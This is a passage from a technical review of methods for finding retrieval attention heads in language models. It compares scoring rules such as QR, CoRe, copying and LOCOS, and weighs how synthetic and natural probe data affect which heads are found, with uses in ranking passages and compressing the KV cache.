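| Tian and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

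Copy-scored heads rank passages slightly worse than all heads together in the four rows that include them. QR heads beat both in every row. Zhang and colleagues had found copy-scored heads better than all heads, by 0.6 points in Llama and 4.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. These results conflict, so the value of copy-scored heads for ranking is doubtful.

Whether CoRe heads are better than QR heads is less clear. Tian and colleagues found that QR heads scored higher than CoRe heads on BEIR in all four models they tested, although the difference in Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.2. In Llama-3.2-1B, CoRe heads scored 36.9, below the 37.7 for all heads. These tests used 200 candidates from a keyword search, while Tran and colleagues mostly used 40 from a search model. The longer list may not fully explain why the results differ, because Tran and colleagues still found that CoRe heads scored higher with 100 candidates.

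The studies agree that CoRe heads do better than QR heads on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which finding the right document takes some reasoning, for example about code or mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tian and colleagues measured a score of 19.5 for CoRe heads and 18.1 for QR heads, and CoRe heads also scored higher in their other three models. Tran and colleagues found that CoRe heads scored higher in all three models they tested on BRIGHT.

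Tian and colleagues conclude that no fixed list of heads is best everywhere, and they trained a small component to choose heads for each question. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved on the better fixed list by 0.5 points on BEIR and 0.3 on BRIGHT. The component learned from general web questions, and it often did worse than CoRe heads on code and mathematics. They suspect that the training questions covered too little of either. Choosing heads for each question therefore still depends on data, because the component has to learn how to choose from some set of questions.

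### Changing the subject of the questions

Tran and colleagues repeated their search with probe data from four other datasets: BioASQ (biomedicine), SciFact (scientific claims), FiQA (finance), and FEVER (general fact-checking). They then used each resulting set of eight heads on BEIR.

| Model | Natural Questions | BioASQ | SciFact | FiQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
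| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 52.2 |

When the subject of the questions changed, at least six of the eight heads stayed the same, and no average moved by more than 0.3 points. Two samples from Natural Questions typically differ by about one head, so changing the subject has little effect beyond ordinary sampling variation. Tran and colleagues separately replaced Natural Questions with MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Seven of the eight heads stayed the same, and the BEIR average didn't change for Llama and fell by 0.1 for Mistral.

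Heads also transfer between languages and kinds of text. The heads that Tran and colleagues found on the English-language Natural Questions improved the ranking of long documents in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, found QR heads in Qwen3-4B with 1,000 questions about stories and used them to rank passages for MuSiQue, a set of Wikipedia questions that need several pieces of evidence. The top three passages included 63.1% of the relevant ones, compared with 57.6% for a model of the same size trained specifically for ranking.

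*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* extends this to other media, with videos in which the same answer comes either as speech or as a one-second banner on the screen. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, most of the top 5% of heads were the same for both formats.

These results are good evidence that the subject of the probe questions matters little for these scores, but not that the probe data as a whole matters little. In each of Tran and colleagues' searches, the model receives a question or claim, one passage that settles it, and many passages that don't. The biomedical and financial sets change the vocabulary but keep this structure. A set that required the model to combine two passages, or to detect that no passage was relevant, might identify different heads. The small changes in the BEIR average are also weak evidence about individual heads, because the ranking adds up the attention of eight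 heads, and replacing one or two rarely changes the order much.

Training can make the initial choice of heads even less important. Li and colleagues trained their model so that the attention of its QR heads ranked passages better, which raised the MuSiQue result from 63.1% to 70.2%. They report that training heads from the middle layers instead worked equally well, so training can turn heads that the search didn't select into good ranking heads.

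In *Re3Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) had the model write out its reasoning about the question and the candidate passages, then scored each head by its attention from that reasoning, instead of from the question, to the relevant passages. They did this because a question often leaves out information needed to find the evidence, such as the name of a person who links two facts. They used 800 labelled examples and kept only the top two heads. After training, their 4-billion-parameter version beat Li and colleagues' trained model by an average of 3.1 points of nDCG@10 over nine benchmarks. The gain can't be credited to the selected heads alone, since they also trained a separate model to write more useful reasoning.

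### How the distractors are built

Tran and colleagues took the distractors in the CoRe probe data from the 100 passages that a search model ranked highest for each question. They discarded any passage that the model rated closer to the question than the correct one, because it might well contain the answer too. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes the hardest distractors. They placed the correct passage in one of the first five positions.

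In an appendix, they varied the distractors and the position of the correct passage. When the distractors came from a keyword search instead of a search model, six of Llama's eight heads stayed the same and the BEIR average fell from 52.1 to 52.0. Placing the correct passage in the middle, near the end or at random changed at most one head and moved the average by no more than 0.1. The position of the correct passage and the method of finding distractors therefore have little influence, as long as the distractors resemble the question.

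None of these variants used easy distractors, such as passages on unrelated subjects. The invented heads X and Y show why that could matter. Suppose we replace distractor 1 with an unrelated passage, and both distractors now get 0.02 of head X's attention while the relevant passage still gets 0.30. Head X's CoRe score rises from 0.26 to 0.89, above head Y's 0.75. A formula that penalises attention to distractors can lower the score of a head like X only if the probe data contains passages that distract it. With only unrelated distractors, the CoRe score would probably pick many of the same heads as the QR score. Tran and colleagues' comparison shows that the contrastive formula finds better ranking heads than the QR score when the distractors are hard, but without a test of the same formula on easy distractors, we can't tell how much it gains from the hard ones.

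## Literal and non-literal retrieval

The copying, QR and CoRe scores measure only where a head attends. In literal retrieval, where a model answers by repeating words in the context, attending to the right word is usually good evidence that a head is useful. In non-literal retrieval, where the model answers from the meaning of words that differ from the answer, a head's attention is weaker evidence of what it contributes.

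### Questions that share no words with the evidence

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that keeps the format of the needle test but removes nearly all the overlap between the question and the needle. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which adds a second step. Other needles rely on common sense. For example, one says that a character has been vegan for years, and the question asks who can't eat fish.

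In Kamradt's needle test, about 90% of the question's words appear in the needle, compared with 7% in NoLiMa. For NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues also removed haystack sentences that resembled the question's keywords or suggested a different answer.

Changing only the question can greatly change a model's accuracy. With texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of questions correctly when they named the landmark in the needle. Accuracy fell to 56.2% when the model had to make one step, such as linking Dresden to the opera house, and to 25.9% when it had to make two. When the one-step questions listed four names to choose from, including the right one, accuracy rose to 93.1%.

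The name "Yuki" appears in the needle, so the model can copy it once it has found the right sentence, but it can't find that sentence by matching the word "Dresden". Gema and colleagues also use "non-literal" for a case that requires something different of a head, where the answer isn't in the text, as when a head attends to "Paris" and the model writes "France".

### How a head can read one word and write another

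The explanation can lie in the head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, or in what the vector at the position it reads already contains.

A head's weight matrices can turn one word into a related one. Because they are the same for every text, they suit facts that don't change, such as which country Paris is in. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a way to measure this from the weights alone. The researcher takes a list of countries and their capitals and counts how often the head promotes the right capital when the input is the country. This requires no probe text, but the researcher still has to choose which word pairs to test.

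NoLiMa assigns names to needles at random, so fixed matrices can't explain how a head gets from an opera house to "Yuki". The name has to come from the text. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at one position often holds information about other tokens. Earlier layers may therefore have copied "Yuki" to the opera house's position before a later head reads that position.

One of Modarressi and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They wrote each needle twice, once with the name before the landmark and once with the name after it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did worse when the name came after. Tokens can receive information only from earlier tokens, so in that version the landmark's position can't contain the name. Modarressi and colleagues suggest this as the reason but didn't examine the models' internal workings. If they are right, a head that attends to the opera house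 passes on a name that earlier layers put there, rather than inferring the person from the building. Searching for heads separately on the two versions would be a good test.

### LOCOS, step by step

Gema and colleagues designed logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS) to take account of both where a head reads and what it writes.

The first step is to calculate how much each position in the text contributes to the correct answer through a given head. Let $y$ be the correct token and $u_y$ the direction with which the model compares its final vector to calculate the logit of $y$. When the model is about to write $y$ at position $t$, the contribution of position $j$ is

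$$\phi_{t,j}=\alpha_{t,j}\,u_y^{\top}W_O W_V\,x_j$$

This number is large only if the head attends to position $j$ and what it writes from there makes the answer more likely. It is negative if the head makes the answer less likely.

Gema and colleagues give a worked example with head 1 in layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements. The text has 3,000 tokens, including a 12-token needle, and the answer is "Yuki". Through this head, the 12 needle tokens together add 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki".

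The second step is to subtract the contribution of an equal length of other text. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, the contrast is

$$C_t=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_{t,j}-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_{t,j}$$

In the example, the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, far more than the needle adds. But they add only $58.3\times 12/2988\approx 0.23$ per 12 tokens, so the contrast is $4.7-0.23=4.47$. Without the adjustment for length, the head would seem to get the answer mostly from irrelevant text. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of a head that raises the logit of "Yuki" equally wherever it attends.

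The last step is to average the contrast over every point where the model writes a correct answer token. In the example, 200 trials provide 247 such points, and the head's final score is 3.8.

LOCOS averages only over trials that the model answers correctly or nearly correctly, which excludes many questions when the model is small. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with 4,000-token texts, and Qwen3-4B answered 30.6%. The probe data therefore depends partly on the model, and LOCOS identifies heads only from questions that the model can already answer.

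### Removing the heads

Gema and colleagues tested Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma-3 (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1-32B. They scored the heads on one-step NoLiMa questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. To remove a head, they replaced its query, the vector that determines which tokens it attends to, with an average query. The head still produces output, but where it attends no longer depends on the question.

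They then tested the models on 800 new trials, using ROUGE-L to compare the words of each reply with those of the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads removed.

| Heads removed from Qwen3-8B | Score after removing 5 | Score after removing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS heads, found on NoLiMa data | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy-scored heads, found on needle data | 0.406 | 0.292 |
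| Copy-scored heads, found on NoLiMa data | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left scores between 0.358 and 0.402. In the other models, removing 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero, except in Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077. In all six models, removing LOCOS heads lowered the score faster than removing either set of copy-scored heads.

### Better-matched data didn't help the copying score

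The heads that the copying score identified on NoLiMa questions mattered slightly less for NoLiMa than those it identified on needle data. Removing 50 of the heads identified on NoLiMa left a score of 0.337, not far below the range for random heads. This suggests that the needle data were not the main problem with the copying score. If they were, searching on NoLiMa questions should have found heads that matter more for NoLiMa.

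The highest copying score of any head fell from 0.97 on needle data to 0.03 on NoLiMa data. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the matching rule, because the token a head attends to is rarely the token the model is writing. Short replies may also have lowered the scores, because Wu and colleagues' formula divides by the length of the needle, and a reply that gives only a name can match just one or two of about a dozen tokens. This limit applies to all heads and wouldn't change their order, but when every score is close to zero, a few chance matches can affect the ranking.

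Gema and colleagues also show mathematically that the copying score and LOCOS should agree under three conditions: the head writes the same token it attends to, its attention falls mostly on one position, and the directions for different tokens barely overlap. These conditions reasonably describe a head that copies a needle, but not one that attends to a landmark and writes a name. More examples of the latter behaviour won't make the copying score detect it.

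Gema and colleagues report no results for LOCOS heads found on needle data, so we can't tell whether LOCOS needs NoLiMa data or how many of the same heads it would have found with the original test.

### How much the write term adds

Unlike the copying score, LOCOS includes what the head writes, drops the matching rule, and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To isolate the effect of the first change, Gema and colleagues tested a version of LOCOS that keeps the comparison but uses only attention weights.

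| Model | Heads removed | Score, LOCOS heads | Score, attention-only heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS heads also mattered more in Gemma-3-12B, while the two sets were about equally important in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only heads mattered more, whether the researchers removed 20 heads or 50.

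In Qwen3-8B, more than half of the improvement over the copying score came from changes other than the write term. With NoLiMa data throughout, replacing the copying score with the attention-only version lowered the result after ablation from 0.337 to 0.148, and adding the write term lowered it to zero. An attention score can therefore find many of the heads behind non-literal retrieval if it doesn't require matching tokens. The QR and CoRe scores don't require a match either, but Gema and colleagues didn't include them in the comparison.

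They tried to explain the Gemma-3-27B result with a tuned lens, a learned adjustment that approximates how later layers change a vector. With this adjustment, LOCOS nearly caught up with the attention-only version when they removed many heads. But the heads it ranked highest were less important than those ordinary LOCOS ranked highest, so the result remains unexplained.

Research on images suggests that the most important heads both attend to the right place and write useful information. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that accept several images and a question about one of them. It ranked heads first by their attention to the right image, and then by how often a small search model trained on each head's output could identify that image. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

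Park and colleagues then removed up to 30 heads at a time while the models answered yes-or-no questions about a set of photographs. Accuracy fell most consistently when they removed heads identified by both attention and output. Removing heads identified only by attention had a smaller, less consistent effect, and removing those identified only by output hardly differed from removing random heads. Heads identified by both measures probably also rank higher on each, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the results favour a score like LOCOS, which multiplies attention by what the head writes, so a head that lacks either scores low.

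### Circularity and general damage

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tested this with the heads that had the most negative LOCOS scores. They say these heads also contribute strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. Removing up to 50 of them left the NoLiMa results near the baseline in all six models.

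This control only partly answers the objection. A head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and lowers the correct answer's logit. We wouldn't expect removing such a head to make the model do worse. A stricter control would use heads that raise the correct answer's logit as much as the LOCOS heads do, but draw on the whole text rather than the needle.

Another possibility is that removing LOCOS heads damages the model in general. Gema and colleagues checked this with three tasks that involve no long text: naming the country a city is in, answering general-knowledge questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on these tasks stayed near the baseline. They also subtracted the relative loss on these tasks from the relative loss on NoLiMa. In every model, the largest gap was wider for LOCOS heads than for copy-scored or random heads.

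These tasks also provide evidence against circularity, because the model would need LOCOS heads for arithmetic too if they only wrote out whatever answer the rest of the model had produced. But the prompts are short and the model can answer them without searching a text, so these tasks can't show whether the heads are specific to retrieval or matter for any use of a long text, such as summarising it. Removing LOCOS heads also lowers accuracy on the MuSiQue and BABILong benchmarks, especially in Qwen3, so the heads matter for other questions about long texts.

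### A possible bias towards late layers

LOCOS compares a head's output directly with the answer's direction, without accounting for how later layers change that output. Later layers can strengthen it, cancel it or turn it into something else. A head in an early layer has more layers after it, so LOCOS may underrate it.

Many of the highest scores are in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Gema and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the top ten groups range from layer 27 to layer 57 of 64, and in Gemma-3-12B they range from the first layer to the last.

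Two checks suggest that the late-layer pattern isn't just a result of how the score is calculated. In Gemma-3-27B, most of the high scores stayed in the same late layers with the tuned lens, although it added two heads in layer 11. Gema and colleagues also used activation patching on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's original signal at a time, and measured how much this favoured the correct answer over its closest competitor. The top ten heads were again mostly in late layers.

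Patching and LOCOS shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important as a group rather than individually necessary. Patching one head at a time can also underestimate a head's importance when other heads can do the same job.

The two methods disagree most clearly about several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B, which LOCOS ranks highly and patching does not. These heads probably don't perform the non-literal step. In the first layer, each position holds information only about its own token, so a head there can't get Yuki's name from the position of a landmark. It would have to attend to the name itself. Alternatively, its high score could be an error caused by ignoring later layers.

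### Literal retrieval with the same heads

Removing LOCOS heads found on NoLiMa data also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though NoLiMa scores fell faster in all six. Gema and colleagues conclude that some of these heads help with both kinds of retrieval and others only with the non-literal kind. But NoLiMa is also the harder task, so its scores may fall faster even if a model uses the same heads for both. Better evidence for separate heads would be a second set whose removal damages literal copying but leaves non-literal tasks intact.

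In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to identify two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7B. Token heads raise the probability of the next token in a repeated random string. Concept heads raise the probability of a later token in a name or word, which suggests that they carry the whole word. For example, Llama-2 splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a concept head makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w". The highest-ranked token heads and concept heads overlapped little.

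When Feucht and colleagues removed the concept heads, the model became worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When they removed the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

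Copying ordinary English words still worked after either set of heads was removed. A model may therefore have more than one way to repeat an English needle, so removing heads and measuring the effect on the needle test could miss heads that matter for meaning.

Feucht and colleagues changed both the text and the scoring rule between the two searches, but they also made a comparison in which only the text changed. They measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in real names and in random strings. In all four models, the largest effects with random strings were at most a third as large as those with real names. With this scoring rule, random strings alone would have given much weaker evidence of the heads that carry whole words.

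## What makes probe data realistic, and when synthetic data works better

"Realistic" covers at least five properties of text that can vary separately, so most comparisons of synthetic and natural probe data change several at once. Feucht and colleagues changed only one by replacing real names with random strings.

| Property | Simple form | Demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the fact | The text repeats the question's words | The fact and the question share few words |
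| Surrounding text | The same few sentences, repeated | Varied natural documents |
| Distractors | Only one passage could hold the answer | Several passages resemble the right one |
| Number of facts | One | Several, which the model must join |
| Distance | The last few sentences are enough | The model needs text from thousands of tokens back |

The needle test has simple wording, simple distractors and few facts, but it nearly always requires the model to use distant text. A novel has natural and varied language, but a model can predict most of the words from the last few sentences. Synthetic data can therefore require more use of distant text than natural text does, and this is the property that matters most for retrieval heads.

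### A grid of synthetic datasets

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett varied the wording of the facts and the surrounding text separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, meaning that they trained the finished models further, to extend their context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each fine-tuned version learned from one dataset, and the researchers then tested it on the real task. They used three tasks:

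- MDQA gives the model many passages, one of which answers the question. A search model chose the others because they resemble the question.
- MuSiQue requires the model to join three facts from different documents.
- SummHay gives the model ten documents and a statement, and asks which two documents support it. The documents often word the point differently.

For MDQA and MuSiQue, the synthetic facts used either real names or made-up four-character names. The researchers surrounded these facts with either varied text written by a language model or a few repeated sentences, such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They also built symbolic versions with almost no natural language. In the MuSiQue version, the model looks up a code in one dictionary to find the name of the next dictionary, reaching the answer after three lookups.

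The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on the real tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The last two columns are about the attention heads the researchers found in each version.

| Fine-tuning data | MDQA, F1 | MuSiQue, F1 | MuSiQue, heads found | Share of these also found with all real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real data | 0.82 | 0.45 | 129 | |
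| Real data, some question types only | 0.80 | 0.32 | 55 | 96% |
| Real names, varied text | 0.37 | 0.37 | 94 | 81% |
| Real names, repeated sentences | 0.41 | 0.41 | 112 | 76% |
| Made-up names, varied text | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67 | 87% |
| Made-up names, repeated sentences | 0.47 | 0.34 | 74 | 82% |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 100 | 87% |
| No fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.22 | | |

### Matching the task mattered more than realism

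Real data worked best on all three tasks, but more realistic synthetic data didn't always beat less realistic synthetic data. On MDQA, made-up names worked better than real ones. Llama fine-tuned on real names in varied text scored an F1 of 0.37 (0.31 in another of the paper's tables), below the 0.45 it scored without fine-tuning. One likely reason is that, during training, a model can answer some questions about real names from memory instead of searching the text. Zhao and colleagues note that some synthetic data offers fewer shortcuts than realistic data. On MuSiQue, however, real names worked better.

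Repeated sentences also worked better than varied text on MuSiQue, where the researchers had lengthened the real examples to 32,000 tokens with the same kind of repeated filler. The repeated training data was therefore closer to the test data, even though it was less natural.

On SummHay, "varied" text meant other statements on the same topic, which served as distractors from the right one. Llama scored 0.70 with these distractors and 0.61 with repeated sentences. With simplified statements, it scored 0.79 with distractors, close to the 0.81 from real data, and 0.65 with repeated sentences. Distractors therefore helped on a task that requires the model to tell related statements apart. For Mistral, the four natural-language synthetic datasets for MuSiQue all scored between 0.17 and 0.23, too close together to clearly favour any property.

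### Fewer heads, mostly the same ones

Zhao and colleagues identified retrieval heads using a version of the copying score that counts only answer tokens. For SummHay, they instead counted how often a head picked out any token of the supporting statement. They classified any head that scored above zero as a retrieval head, a much looser cut-off than the 0.1 used by Wu and colleagues.

On MuSiQue, Llama had 129 such heads after training on real data. After training on synthetic data, it had 112 with real names and repeated sentences, 74 with made-up names and repeated sentences, and 100 with the symbolic task. Between 76% and 87% of the heads in each synthetic list were also in the real-data list. If the lists were unrelated, the figure would be about 13%, because the real-data list contains 129 of the model's 1,024 heads.

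Restricting the real data to questions built from certain types of relation produced the shortest list, with 55 heads, of which 53 were also in the full real-data list. Narrowing the range of questions reduced the number of heads more than replacing the names or the surrounding text did.

These counts are sensitive to the cut-off, which was loose. The researchers scored heads on the tenth of each dataset they had held out from training, or about 40 examples for MuSiQue, and a head made the list if it copied just one answer token in one example. The heads that the synthetic searches missed mostly had low scores, averaging about 0.04 to 0.05 on the real data, compared with about 0.10 to 0.12 for the heads on both lists. A higher cut-off would remove many of these missed heads from the real-data list too.

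Synthetic data also doesn't always identify fewer heads than real data. In Mistral, the real MuSiQue data identified 111 heads, and the five synthetic datasets identified between 126 and 178. On SummHay, real data identified 91, while two of the synthetic datasets identified almost 500, nearly half the heads in the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because each layer in Mistral can attend only to a limited window of text.

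### Does finding the same heads predict performance?

For each dataset, Zhao and colleagues compared the share of real-data heads it recovered with the F1 of the model trained on it. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the datasets in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For Llama, the correlation was 1.00 on SummHay, 0.75 on MuSiQue and only 0.22 on MDQA. For Mistral, it was 0.82, 0.40 and 0.16, respectively.

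These correlations are based on only six to nine points per task. The published Llama figures also appear to include the real dataset as a point. It recovers 100% of its own heads by definition and has the highest F1, so including it raises the correlation. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.60 on MuSiQue and −0.12 on MDQA, but stays at 1.00 on SummHay, where five datasets remain.

For two of the MDQA datasets, recovering more of the real-data heads did not mean a higher F1. Training on made-up names in varied text recovered 80% of those heads but gave an F1 of only 0.49, while training on real questions that begin with "who" recovered 63% and gave 0.65. Using the right heads may be necessary for a good result, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but a model can have most of them and still do badly.

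### Moving head outputs from one model to another

If two models use the same heads but one performs worse, its heads may be working less effectively. Zhao and colleagues tested this with activation patching between models. They gave both models the same question and, while the model trained on synthetic data processed the text, replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the model trained on real data. They made no further changes while it generated its answer.

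They repeated this with heads on both lists, heads only on the real-data list, and the same number of random heads. The table shows the F1 of several Llama models trained on synthetic data. The researchers fine-tuned only the attention heads in the first four rows, and the feed-forward networks as well in the last row.

| Task and fine-tuning data | No patching | Heads on both lists | Heads only on the real-data list | Random heads |
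|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| MDQA, made-up names, repeated sentences | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| MDQA, real names, repeated sentences | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue, made-up names, varied text | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| MDQA, symbolic, all parts fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The first row fits the explanation well. Patching the shared heads closed about three quarters of the gap to the model trained on real data, while patching the other two groups made little difference. Symbolic training apparently involved the right heads but didn't make them work well on real text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training changes what earlier layers pass to the heads, so the heads learn to handle signals that differ from those in real documents.

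But the first row also shows the largest gain from shared heads in the whole experiment. In the third row, random heads helped most, which suggests that inserting almost any signals from a better model can improve a worse one. In the fourth, patching the shared heads lowered performance. When the researchers fine-tuned only Llama's attention heads, the shared heads were the best of the three groups in 11 of 17 comparisons. When they fine-tuned the whole model, heads found only with real data were best in seven settings and shared heads in six. The striking symbolic result on MDQA also became a loss.

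### Two things change between the lists

Zhao and colleagues' experiment can't isolate the effect of the probe data, because the training data changes with it. The real-data list comes from a model trained on real examples and scored on other real examples. The symbolic list comes from a different model, trained and scored on symbolic examples. A head could be missing from the symbolic list because symbolic training never strengthened it, or because the symbolic examples used for scoring don't activate it.

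Scoring every fine-tuned model on every dataset would separate the effects of probe data and training. Differences between datasets within one model would come from the probe data, and differences between models on one dataset would come from training. Patching can't replace this test, because it starts from the same lists of heads. The head counts are still useful evidence of what happens when researchers use synthetic data throughout, but we can't use them to determine which heads a search with synthetic questions would miss in an ordinary model.

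### When passkeys work better than natural text

In one case from research on saving memory, synthetic data worked better than realistic data for identifying heads. While a language model writes, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each layer so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This KV cache grows with the length of the text, and Llama-3-8B needs at least 137 GB for a million tokens. If some heads don't use distant text, they can discard most of their cache, so researchers need to identify them. Researchers in this field usually call probe data "calibration data".

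Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define a retrieval head by what happens when they take distant text away. A head counts if the model's output changes substantially once the head can see only the most recent tokens and the first few, which many heads attend to whatever the text contains. To measure this, they give each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

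$$\text{output}=\alpha\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{restricted attention}$$

In models where several heads share one cache, the whole group gets a single gate. All gates start at 1. The researchers then adjust them, and nothing else in the model, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}+0.05\sum_h|\alpha_h|$$

The first term measures how far the model's final vectors have moved from those of the unrestricted model, and the second penalizes open gates. If a head attends only to nearby text, its full and restricted outputs are almost the same. Closing its gate then reduces the penalty and barely changes the first term, so the gate falls towards 0. Closing the gate of a head that retrieves distant text increases the first term, so that gate stays open. After 2,000 training steps, the heads with the highest gate values keep their full cache.

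The probe data is a long text from a collection of book chapters and other literature, with ten passkeys hidden at random places. Each passkey is a sequence of 32 random words. The model has to recall all ten at the end, and the researchers measure the change only on the passkey words, so every scored word depends on distant text.

Few words in ordinary text depend on something much earlier, such as the name of a character who hasn't appeared for several chapters. Suppose 20 of a passage's 10,000 tokens do, and closing one head's gate raises the model's error by 1 on each of those tokens and by nothing elsewhere. Averaged over the passage, the error rises by only 0.002. With a penalty of 0.05 for an open gate, training would close the gate, and the method would miss the head. Averaged over the 20 tokens alone, the error would rise by 1, so the gate would stay open.

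Xiao and colleagues compared their passkey method with training the gates on natural text using the usual next-word error on all tokens. The gates trained on passkeys gave clearly better results in Mistral-7B. Scoring heads on the passkey data only by where they attend did much worse than the gates, so synthetic data alone was not enough.

The comparison with natural text has limits. One of the two tests asked the model to find an eight-word passkey in a text of 30,000 words, which is nearly the task the gates were trained on. The other was MMLU, a set of exam questions that doesn't require a long text. The error measure also changed along with the data. A fairer comparison would keep the natural text but measure the error only on words that depend on distant passages. If gates trained this way did as well as the passkey gates, the problem with natural text would be that many of its words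 are easy to predict, not that it is natural.

Heads found with passkeys can still be good enough for natural tasks. Xiao and colleagues kept the full cache for a quarter of the heads in a Llama-2 model, or half in a Llama-3 model, chosen this way. On most of 14 tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of long documents, the models performed about as well as with a full cache for every head. However, these shares are much larger than the few per cent of heads that Wu and colleagues selected, so they could include many heads that natural questions require but a passkey search ranks low.

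### Later methods that return to natural text

*Cache Me If You Can* (2025) argues that passkeys require only simple recall, while real uses may need more complex abilities. Its method, PruLong, also sorts heads into those that keep a full cache and those that don't, but trains on books and code repositories with the ordinary next-word prediction error. This natural text contains many kinds of long-range dependency, such as a call to a function defined thousands of tokens earlier, so it may avoid some of the weakness that Xiao and colleagues describe. But PruLong also changes the training objective and the form of the gates, so a difference in results between the two methods can't be attributed to the data alone.

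In *LKV*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested DuoAttention with a much smaller cache. LKV uses about 23,000 training samples to learn how many tokens each head should keep, and it also learns which tokens to keep. On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.5 with its full cache. With 15% of the cache, it scored 46.7 using LKV and 31.0 using DuoAttention.

The methods differ in more than their data, so this large gap may not be due to passkeys. DuoAttention gives each head either the full cache or very little of it, and was originally tested with half the cache on a model of similar design. At 15%, most heads that would normally keep the full cache have to lose it. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues kept the rule for choosing tokens fixed and changed only how much each head could keep. Learned amounts scored 44.1 and equal amounts 38.1, so a good estimate of how much each head should keep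 is clearly valuable, but the test doesn't show whether passkeys could have produced the same estimates.

### A needle test that requires reasoning

Researchers can also make the needle test more demanding. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Heads Matter* to decide how much cache each head should get. Their needle combines a reasoning step, a wrong answer and the right answer. In one example, the model has to work out from John's and Mary's ages that John is younger, and then name his favourite thing.

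They also changed the scoring rule, because the copying score gives most heads zero, which makes it hard to divide the cache among them. The new rule adds up whichever of a head's several highest attention weights fall on the right answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens. As the model writes one of them, a head's three highest weights are 0.4 on the first word of the text and 0.3 and 0.1 on two answer tokens. The copying score gives the head zero for that step, while the new rule gives it $(0.3+0.1)/3\approx 0.13$.

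Fu and colleagues tested the two changes in turn, so their study is one of the few that separate the effect of the data from the effect of the score. They limited the cache to an average of 128 tokens per head, or about 1.5% of the texts' length, and averaged the results over six question-answering datasets from LongBench.

| Scoring rule and probe data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score, ordinary needles | 30.38 | 31.01 |
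| New score, ordinary needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
| New score, reasoning needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |

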